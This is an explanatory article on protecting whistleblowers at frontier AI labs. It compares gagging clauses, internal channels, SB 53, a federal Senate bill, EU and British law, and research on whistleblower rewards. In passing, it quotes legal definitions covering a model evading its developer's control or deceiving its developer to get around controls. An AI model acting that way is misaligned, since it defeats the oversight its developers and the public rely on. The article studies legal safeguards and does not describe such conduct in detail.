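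| Not criticising the company while employed | Partly, if safety concerns are exempt |
| Not criticising the company after leaving | No, except perhaps in a freely negotiated settlement that binds both sides |
| Keeping the agreement itself secret | No |
| Losing vested equity for criticism | No |

DeepMind's non-compete clauses keep some staff out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google evidently thinks a year is long enough to keep a researcher with valuable technical knowledge away from a rival, so it is hard to see why it would need a lifetime ban on criticism from the same researcher.

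A confidentiality clause can also be too broad if the company calls almost everything confidential. An anonymous Google employee sued over this in California. The *Sixth Amended and Supplemental Complaint* (2022) challenges only the breadth of Google's policies and expressly excludes trade secrets and consumer privacy. The employee also described a programme called "Stopleaks" that required staff to report colleagues' disclosures.

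A judge agreed that the contracts were too broad, because they stopped staff from describing their work to other potential employers and so worked like an illegal non-compete. The judge did not rule on the claim that they blocked whistleblowing, according to a report reproduced by the law firm Outten & Golden. Google later settled without admitting wrongdoing. About 100,000 employees were to receive roughly $20 to $70 each, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. Payments this small won't make a company of Google's size rewrite its contracts, though a court order might.

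### How the labs handle concerns internally

Companies often answer complaints about gagging clauses by pointing to their internal reporting channels. Since January 2026, a California law has set a minimum standard for these channels at the largest developers. Employees who work on catastrophic risks must have an anonymous way to report them, and the company must send whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its directors and senior officers every quarter, except with anyone accused in them. The law doesn't require an outside investigator, and it probably doesn't cover a complaint about an ordinary military contract.

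OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared seven AI companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Its integrity hotline takes anonymous reports, but the company decides who investigates them.

Anthropic had a smaller version of OpenAI's problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism. He said Anthropic was removing these terms, would not enforce them against people with safety concerns, and would let anyone who had signed one say so. That October the company put a similar commitment into its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that version, staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy,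 and reports about the officer could go to the board. This process is more specific than a general promise to listen, but it covers only breaches of Anthropic's own rules, which the company can relax.

Google says DeepMind staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated channels and that its policies forbid retaliation, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. In its public replies to the protest, Google did not say whether these channels are anonymous or who investigates complaints. Senior leaders are poorly placed to investigate complaints about a contract they approved.

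None of the three seems to have adopted the most demanding part of the 2024 letter, a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to an independent organisation with technical expertise. This would matter most for the people with the best information. If four researchers ran a test and one of them reports the result, managers can guess who it was from the details, even if the hotline hides the name. An outside body could question all four, also ask for the records of several other tests, and present its findings to the company without showing anyone the original report.

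## Whistleblower law: one disclosure under American, European and British rules

A company can design its own reporting channel, but the law determines whether it may punish someone who reports outside that channel. The rules differ so much from place to place that they are easiest to compare by following one hypothetical case through each set.

An engineer at a frontier lab builds the software her colleagues use to access new models. In its safety framework, the lab promises that before staff widely use a model, a specialist team will test whether it can carry out cyberattacks without human help. The team is behind schedule, and an executive lets several hundred programmers start using the newest model anyway. The model has done no harm so far, and the engineer knows of no law against skipping the test. She wants to tell someone who can act on it and to keep her job.

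### California makes the promise binding

If she works in San Francisco, the lab has probably broken the law without her realising it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. This duty applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. If a developer fails to follow its framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

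A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company under this duty, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter anyone. The duty still helps the engineer, because breaking the framework now breaks a statute, and she can report that as a violation of law.

The lab has some possible defences. SB 53 covers frameworks only so far as they deal with catastrophic risk, so a skipped test for political bias wouldn't be covered. A company that wrote "we aim to test" has promised less than one that wrote "we will test". The lab can also change its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. During those 30 days, the engineer could be holding the company to a promise it has already withdrawn. But she needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has violated the Act, even if she turns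 out to be wrong.

SB 53 also protects some reports of danger when the company has broken no rule. The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must result from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

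- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The engineer would find it hard to use this part of the law, because nobody ran the test and so nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. If the previous model had come close to the lab's own danger threshold, she could reasonably argue that a more capable one might cross it. Without such evidence, she should report that the lab broke its framework.

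### Who counts as a covered employee

The new whistleblower rules protect only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

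The colleague who was supposed to run the cyberattack test clearly qualifies. The engineer probably doesn't, because she builds internal tools. The definition also seems to leave out outside contractors, including those hired to find faults in the lab's models.

*California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026), which introduces a radio interview with the journalist Jason Winshell, reports that internet freedom advocates consider the law too watered down to protect whistleblowers effectively. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as a whole, rather than its whistleblower provisions specifically, as "much narrower than its predecessor". That predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on serious risks as employees for whistleblower purposes.

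The critics are right that the definition is narrow, but this makes little difference to the engineer. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute to a government agency or a supervisor. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not "covered". Skipping the promised test is probably a violation, so the law protects her if she reports it as one.

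The definition matters much more when a lab has weak rules. Suppose the company ran every test it had promised and got alarming results, but its framework allowed it to continue because competitors were close behind. SB 53 would protect a member of the safety team who reported the danger. The engineer might know just as much, but she would have no violation to report, and the new rules wouldn't cover her.

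### Making the report in California

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist or a campaign group. It also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which is odd because large developers must send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An official there could compare the company's summary with what the engineer knows. She can still report a violation to the office under the general law, and the Attorney General may pass her report on to it.

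SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which covered employees can use if they believe "in good faith" that they have found a danger or a violation. Protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, a higher standard. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion can therefore use the channel, but may have no protection under SB 53 if her manager works out who she is. Companies should explain this difference in the notice of rights they must give covered employees, and the legislature could remove it by using the lower standard for both.

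The public will learn little about individual cases because employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed, which should at least show whether employees are using the law.

### Proving why the company fired her

Suppose the lab dismisses the engineer's colleague on the safety team a month after he reported the skipped test, citing poor work. Under SB 53, he must first show, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, that his report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. It doesn't have to be the only reason or the main one. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

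This rule addresses the most common problem in retaliation cases, that employers rarely admit their motive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. SB 53's burden of proof would suit such a dispute, but the Act probably wouldn't cover it, because the danger a chatbot poses to children is unlikely to fit the definition of catastrophic risk.

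An employee who sues can also ask the court for an order that stops the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This could help a researcher more than compensation several years later, since after a long absence he would know little about the company's current models. If he wins, the court can make the company pay his legal fees. SB 53 sets no amount for damages but lets him also seek remedies under other California laws. The general whistleblower law already has the same burden of proof, so the engineer would benefit from it too.

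### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Congress has not passed, would cover many more people than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout the country, whatever their jobs. It would also apply to employers of any size, regardless of how much computing power they use.

The bill covers reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin stresses that employees would have to prove only that they acted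 in good faith, not that anyone broke the law. The bill's wording is slightly stricter and requires a reasonable belief.

This bill does not cover the engineer's case well. No federal law requires a lab to follow its safety framework, and a breach of California's law is not a breach of federal law. She would have to argue that the company had ignored a substantial and specific danger, which, as in California, is hard to show without the test. Her case would be stronger if the company had told investors or a federal customer that it had tested the model, because that might be fraud. It would also be stronger if the skipped test had checked how well the lab protected the model's weights against theft, because a security lapse counts even without proof of danger.

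Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress should expand its current proposals. Congress could help in this case with a short addition that defines an AI violation to include a material breach of a developer's published safety framework. Some labs might respond by publishing vaguer frameworks, but labs in California already have a reason to do that.

An employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company who could deal with the problem. The bill, like SB 53, does not protect disclosures to the press. If the employer retaliated, the steps would be as follows:

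1. The employee complains to the Department of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days for a complaint.

2. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

3. The burden of proof is much the same as in California. The employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

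4. An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would allow six years for a claim. That is the main limit for going to court, but it could mislead someone deciding what to do after losing a job. An employee must first complain to the Labor Department, and missing the 90-day deadline for that complaint might end the case. If Congress intends people to have six years, it should state a separate deadline for the first complaint.

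With lost pay doubled, an engineer who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million plus interest, instead of $600,000. But frontier labs pay much of their staff's income in shares, and the bill doesn't specify whether lost shares count as back pay. For a senior researcher, counting them could add more money than the doubling.

The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away, including contracts that send disputes to private arbitration first. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages people from approaching the government. The ban on waivers addresses this and also covers former employees, so a company could not cancel someone's vested shares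 because she had written to a senator. However, the bill would not void a lifetime ban on criticising the company in public.

### Grassley's attempt to pass the bill in September 2026

Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. According to Senator Chris Coons's office (2025), Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, were to introduce a matching bill in the House of Representatives. Later, 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support.

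In late September 2026, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill quickly without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills from being fast-tracked that month, and Grassley's was probably one of them. Legal 500 described his bill as still pending on 5 November.

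One objection was enough to block the bill, so the failure is little evidence of how many senators oppose it. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes many such requests in the last week before the election campaign, with senators from both parties blocking each other's bills. The Kids Online Safety Act failed in the same way.

The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democratic control may help the bill, since half of its original Senate sponsors were Democrats. But a member will have to reintroduce it, and it will compete for time with the many investigations of technology companies that Democrats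 have promised.

### Illinois, Connecticut and New York

Illinois and Connecticut have also passed laws to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. In Illinois, the engineer could also rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Since 2025, it has protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state will have a portal for reporting safety incidents, but the portal doesn't stop employers from punishing employees who use it. For protection, the engineer would need New York's general labour law, which covers employees, former employees and many contractors who report a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to the public. It is broader than California's special law in that it protects people who report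 such a danger whether or not they work on safety.

### The European Union

If the engineer worked in Dublin, she would bring any claim under the Irish law that implements the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff.

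Her difficulty is showing that skipping the test could breach the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But these duties mainly cover models that a company places on the European market, so they may not apply to a model that only the company's own programmers use for purely internal work.

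The directive can still apply, because it covers breaches that are very likely to happen, as well as conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. If the lab plans to release the model in Europe next month and has no plan to run the test, the engineer can report the breach she expects. The same applies if the internal model is a new version of one that Europeans already use. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it.

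The lab's own safety framework also matters, though less directly than in California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to writing and following such a framework. Companies use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that breaks its framework loses some of its evidence of compliance, but doesn't automatically breach the Act.

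If the engineer gets past this problem, the directive offers her more than either American law. She can report inside the company or go straight to a national authority or the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models and accepts anonymous reports. The AI Office can propose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

She can also tell a journalist and keep her protection if she has reported to an authority and it takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can do so sooner if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months. These deadlines make it clear when an earlier process has failed, which *A Right to Warn* left vague.

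An employee who suffers harm after a report also has an easier task in court. Once she shows that she made the report and that her employer then treated her badly, the court must presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had another justification. In California she would still need evidence connecting the report to the treatment. Employers can't use contracts to remove these rights, and an employee isn't liable for revealing confidential information if she reasonably believed she had to reveal it to expose the breach.

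However, most staff at frontier labs work outside the EU. If the engineer stayed in San Francisco and sent her report to the AI Office, the office could use it, but she probably couldn't rely on the directive if her employer fired her. She would need to check whether her local law protected reports to a foreign authority.

### Britain

Britain has no special statute for AI whistleblowers. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers in every industry who disclose information about certain problems, provided they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The information must tend to show a problem such as a criminal offence, a breach of a legal obligation, danger to someone's health or safety, or deliberate concealment of one of these.

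If an engineer in London describes the skipped test as a danger, the Act requires her to believe reasonably that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is "likely" to be endangered. Tribunals tend to read "likely" as more probable than not, and without test results she may not be able to meet that standard.

The London engineer could instead rely on a breach of a legal obligation. Britain has no law that requires a lab to follow its safety framework, but the Act covers breaches of British or foreign law, wherever they happen. If she works for a group that has to follow its framework under SB 53, she can argue that her information tends to show a breach of Californian law. Whether SB 53 applies to the particular British subsidiary may be complicated, but she doesn't need to settle that question if her belief is reasonable.

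California's SB 53 has probably strengthened the position of staff at Google DeepMind in London, although it doesn't mention them. In their reports, they should identify the promise the company broke and state that SB 53 makes it binding, because a vague email about "cutting corners on safety" would be much easier for the company to dismiss.

The engineer's safest choice in Britain is to tell her employer, because a reasonable belief is enough. She can also tell a regulator on an official list if the problem is within that regulator's remit and she reasonably believes her information is substantially true. The list was drawn up for established industries and doesn't appear to include the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The Health and Safety Executive is on the list, but it isn't an obvious place to report an untested language model.

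She has to meet further conditions to go to anyone else, such as a newspaper or California's Attorney General. She must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, she can't be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. In most cases she must also have told her employer first, or reasonably expect punishment if she did. The conditions are looser when the problem is exceptionally serious. A sensible plan would be to report the skipped test internally, wait a few weeks, and then send the same facts to the Attorney General.

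British rules on proof are less generous to the employee than the others. In a claim for unfair dismissal, the disclosure must be the employer's only or main reason for dismissing her, so a company might win by showing that it was only one of several lesser ones. If she hasn't worked there long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, she has to prove the reason herself. The test is easier to meet for lesser punishments, such as a lost bonus, where the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer.

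A whistleblowing claim requires no minimum period of employment, and compensation has no cap. A dismissed employee can also apply within seven days for "interim relief". If the tribunal thinks she is likely to win, it can order the employer to keep paying her until the full hearing. This is valuable when tribunal cases can take more than a year, but for many people the deadline will pass before they find a lawyer.

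Section 43J of the Act voids gagging terms so far as they would prevent a protected disclosure. It covers settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, so a company can't pay a departing engineer to keep quiet about the skipped test and then enforce that promise. But the disclosure must qualify for protection under the other rules. An engineer who goes to a newspaper too early has not made a protected disclosure, so her confidentiality clause still binds her.

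### The skipped test under each law

| | California | Federal bill (not in force) | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff responsible for catastrophic risks; other employees if they report a violation | Current and former employees and contractors | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | Employees and many other workers |
| Does the skipped test qualify? | Probably, as a breach of the framework | Doubtful without evidence of danger | Probably only if the model is on the European market or about to be | Probably, by way of Californian law |
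| Outside recipients | Attorney General and federal authorities; other agencies for violations | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | National authorities and the AI Office; the public under some conditions | Listed regulators; anyone else under stricter conditions |
| Proof of retaliation | The report contributed to the punishment; the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence | Much the same as California | The employer must prove another justification | For dismissal, the report must be the main reason |
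| Main remedies | Court order during the case, legal fees, other state remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Uncapped compensation, sometimes pay until the hearing |

### A lawful military contract

Now suppose the lab ran every test it had promised. It has signed and publicly announced a lawful contract to supply the model to the US armed forces. The engineer thinks it is wrong to help an army choose whom to kill. She tells her manager, writes to officials, and finally speaks to a newspaper. The lab fires her.

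In California the engineer has no violation to report. She can't easily report a catastrophic risk either, because SB 53's definition excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". The Act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. The federal exclusion doesn't cover a sale to a foreign army, such as Israel's, but she would still have to show a risk of one of the listed kinds of catastrophe. An airstrike that an officer orders with the help of AI doesn't obviously fit any of them.

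The federal bill would probably not help her. A lawful contract isn't a breach of federal law, and the company would say that supplying the armed forces reduces dangers to national security. A model that misidentifies people in drone footage might count as a danger to "public safety" if the company knew about the fault and ignored it, but it is unclear whether the phrase would include civilians in another country. In any case, the bill doesn't protect newspaper interviews.

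The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the lab also sells a general-purpose model to ordinary European customers, the model still has to meet the Act's requirements, but selling it to an army doesn't breach them. The Whistleblower Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so the engineer couldn't rely on it to reveal classified details.

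British law gives a whistleblower the best argument, because the Employment Rights Act 1996 covers danger to "any individual", anywhere in the world, even if the danger isn't unlawful. Suppose an engineer in London tells her manager that the model mistook civilians for fighters in one image out of ten in the company's own tests, and that the customer plans to use it for targeting. A tribunal might well protect her, because she has disclosed facts that tend to show a danger to people's lives. If she says only that the company shouldn't work with armies, the Act probably wouldn't protect her, because it covers disclosures of information and she has only expressed an opinion. The Act also doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, as revealing defence information could be under the Official Secrets Act.

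Some American states protect political speech under separate laws. Connecticut bars private employers from punishing employees for exercising their constitutional right to free speech, unless the speech substantially interferes with their work or their relationship with the employer. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which might protect an engineer who joined a weekend march against military AI. These laws fit a moral objection better than whistleblower law does, because the employee doesn't have to show a violation or a danger. But few frontier lab employees work in Connecticut, and an engineer there who attacked her employer's contract in a newspaper could expect a dispute over whether she had damaged the working relationship.

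A moral objector may still find something she can report. The lab might have told the Pentagon that it ran a test it had skipped, or learned that the customer was using the model to commit war crimes. She could disclose this, and her opposition to the contract wouldn't make it lawful for the company to punish her for doing so. She would still have to do her assigned work on the contract unless she had a separate legal right to refuse it.

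## A proposed AI whistleblower office and the record of earlier whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws mostly limit what an employer may do after an employee reports a problem. They do less to persuade employees to report, or to make sure that someone competent reads what they send. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose a central office to do both for the AI industry. It would take tips about breaches of AI rules, investigate them, protect whistleblowers and pay some of them. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries to learn why people report wrongdoing and what holds them back.

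### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

They drew the cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, newspaper articles and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and how the report unfolded.

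Motives were hard to establish because whistleblowers look better if they acted out of conscience than for money or revenge. Beri and Baker therefore compared several people's accounts and also looked at colleagues who knew about the problem and kept quiet. Where the evidence was thin, they marked the field as unclear. Many of their results are therefore ranges, with all unclear cases treated as "no" in the lower figure and "yes" in the upper.

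| What Beri and Baker found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | 90–93% |
| Had a moral motive, perhaps among others | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Reported inside the organisation first | 50% |
| Made their last report to an outsider | at least 83% |
| Had fear of retaliation to overcome | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
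| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Helped their career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The figure for money is weak evidence of how many employees would respond to a reward, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. The figure for anonymity probably far understates how many whistleblowers seek it, because people who stay anonymous rarely appear on lists of famous names. Of the four who sought anonymity, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner lost it, both after leaking American government secrets.

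The shift from internal to external reporting is partly a product of the lists, because an employee whose manager quietly fixes the problem never becomes a famous whistleblower. The shift is therefore weaker evidence against internal channels than it appears.

The same difficulty affects nearly everything in the table. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports eventually succeeded, so it leaves out those whose reports failed and those who noticed a problem but never reported it. If most silent employees also had moral qualms, we can't conclude that qualms led people to report just because 87% of whistleblowers had them. The true rate of retaliation could be higher than 57–67%, because whistleblowers who fail have no public sympathy to protect them, or lower, because their employers may have less reason to punish them. An AI whistleblower office would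 exist largely to reach people who would otherwise stay silent, the group we know least about.

### Ten recommendations

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any fine that results from their tip.
2. Set fines high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid employers to retaliate, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for a complaint.
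4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Secure the office's computers so that nobody can steal whistleblowers' identities.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise the office through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
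10. Possibly add an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act each came up in at least 40% of the 30 cases, which is a good reason to protect people who report and to run an office that visibly acts on reports. The cases give much weaker support for rewards, and the argument for them comes almost entirely from other research.

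The advice service may be the most useful part of the proposal for AI, and it would be cheap. The hypothetical engineer whose lab skipped a promised cyberattack test didn't know that California's SB 53 made the promise binding. A lawyer at the office could have told her in one phone call. The service could also help whistleblowers cope with stress. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

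### Who exposes corporate fraud

Larger studies avoid some of the problems of a list of famous whistleblowers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

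Employees exposed 17% of those 152 frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10% and the securities regulator, the SEC, 7%. Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by access to information, because employees come across evidence in their ordinary work while a securities regulator has to search for it.

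More than a third of the employees who came forward concealed their identity. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly, though that percentage is based on only 17 people.

In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied a far larger sample of more than 5,000 lawsuits and reached a less gloomy conclusion. The lawsuits were brought under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of the proceeds. By the whistleblowers' own account, retaliation was again common. Companies fired more than a third of them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. But among 89 whistleblowers whose careers Dey and colleagues could trace online, 52% found a next job at least as good as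 their previous one.

Dey et al. also compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age and position. The whistleblowers' income was about $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower, even ten years after the lawsuit. Their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of the loss. That figure is an average, and most whistleblowers probably got nothing, since only 30% of the suits settled, according to an earlier paper by the same team (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019).

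These losses are a poor guide to what an AI researcher would risk. Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so a researcher who forfeited $2 million in shares but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing.

### Whether rewards and protections work

The American government pays for much of the country's medical care, so healthcare employees who expose fraud can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for heavy regulation and for how hierarchical the companies were.

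They found no sign that protection alone had a similar effect. In 2002 Congress strengthened protection for employees who report accounting fraud, and the share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. But this is weak evidence that protection doesn't work. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which alone would have lowered the employees' share to between 14% and 15% if everyone else had exposed as many frauds as before. The data also ended in 2004, only two years after the change.

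The best test of rewards comes from Dey and colleagues. At different times, three American appeals courts issued decisions that raised what whistleblowers could expect to earn, but only in the districts under each court. The researchers compared those districts with the rest of the country before and after each decision. Where expected rewards rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The share that the Justice Department joined rose by 3.2% and the share that settled by 3%. If the extra suits had mostly been worthless, the share that settled should have fallen. Investigations also became 36.5% longer, which the researchers treat as a sign of more valuable information, although a busier department might also take longer.

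Rewards may prevent wrongdoing as well as expose it. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) studied four groups of successful lawsuits over Medicare, the government's health insurance for older and disabled people. He compared spending on the treatments that whistleblowers had identified as fraudulent with spending on similar treatments that no lawsuit had challenged. The suits produced $1.9 billion in settlements, but he estimates that they saved Medicare $18.9 billion over five years because providers stopped billing for the same treatments. These were among the largest successful cases, so an average suit would save much less. He also measured the effect of particular lawsuits and did not compare outcomes with and without rewards.

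Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, came closer to that comparison. The SEC began paying whistleblowers in 2011 at companies nationwide, which left no obvious control group. But 17 states and the District of Columbia already had laws that let whistleblowers earn money by exposing fraud at companies whose shares the state pension fund owned, so the SEC's scheme changed less for those companies. Berger and Lee found that the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at companies the state laws didn't cover, relative to those they did.

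They inferred that probability from warning signs in company accounts and did not observe the drop in fraud directly. The law behind the SEC's scheme also forbids retaliation, so it is hard to attribute the drop to the money alone. But Berger and Lee found that the older state laws deterred more fraud where the rewards were larger, which suggests that money was at least part of the reason.

The evidence for rewards is fairly strong when the wrongdoing is financial. Protection is harder to study because governments usually introduce it everywhere at the same time and often alongside other reforms. It still seems worth having, if only because a whistleblower who loses her job needs income right away, and any reward may take five or ten years to arrive.

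### How the SEC calculates a reward

The SEC pays a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects if the penalties in the case exceed $1 million. Suppose a lab lied to its investors about safety tests, an employee reported it, and the SEC imposed a $50 million penalty but collected only $40 million. The employee would receive between 10% and 30% of the $40 million, or $4 million to $12 million.

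Beri and Baker would pay AI whistleblowers an even higher percentage unless the fines were very large, because whistleblowers may give up lucrative careers in a small industry where people know each other. They add that the reward must stay below the fine, because otherwise an employee and her company could break the law together, collect the reward and share the profit.

### Why a share of the fine suits AI badly

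This formula works when the law already forbids the conduct and the fines are large. The engineer who reports the skipped cyberattack test is reporting a breach of the law, but SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. A single violation could therefore never earn her an award under the SEC's threshold. Without the threshold, the maximum fine would earn her between $100,000 and $300,000, less than one year's pay for many researchers at frontier labs. Even at 30%, the fine would have to be almost $5.7 million to replace the $1.7 million in shares that Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose at OpenAI.

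A whistleblower whose reward is 30% of the fine gets nothing for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, because there is no fine. For example, if a lab's safety framework lets it release a model despite alarming test results, an employee who reports this gets no reward, even though hers may be the most important tip the government receives that year. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a system in which regulators would approve frontier models, also suggests that new kinds of AI risk may need additional protections or rewards.

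Timing is also a problem. Leder-Luis points out that the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers in proportion to past fraud and gives them nothing for the future fraud they deter. A report about a dangerous model is valuable almost entirely for the harm it can prevent. Ideally, it arrives before release, when the company may have done little that it could be fined for.

A formula like the SEC's may even encourage people to wait. In an experiment by Scheetz and Wall, office workers and managers who knew about the SEC's scheme appeared more inclined to delay a report. Interviews suggested that people were unsure whether the $1 million threshold referred to the fraud or the penalty. Anyone who thought it meant the fraud would have a reason to let it grow. Such a delay would be expensive in a case of accounting fraud and could be disastrous if the report were about a model that helps people make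 weapons.

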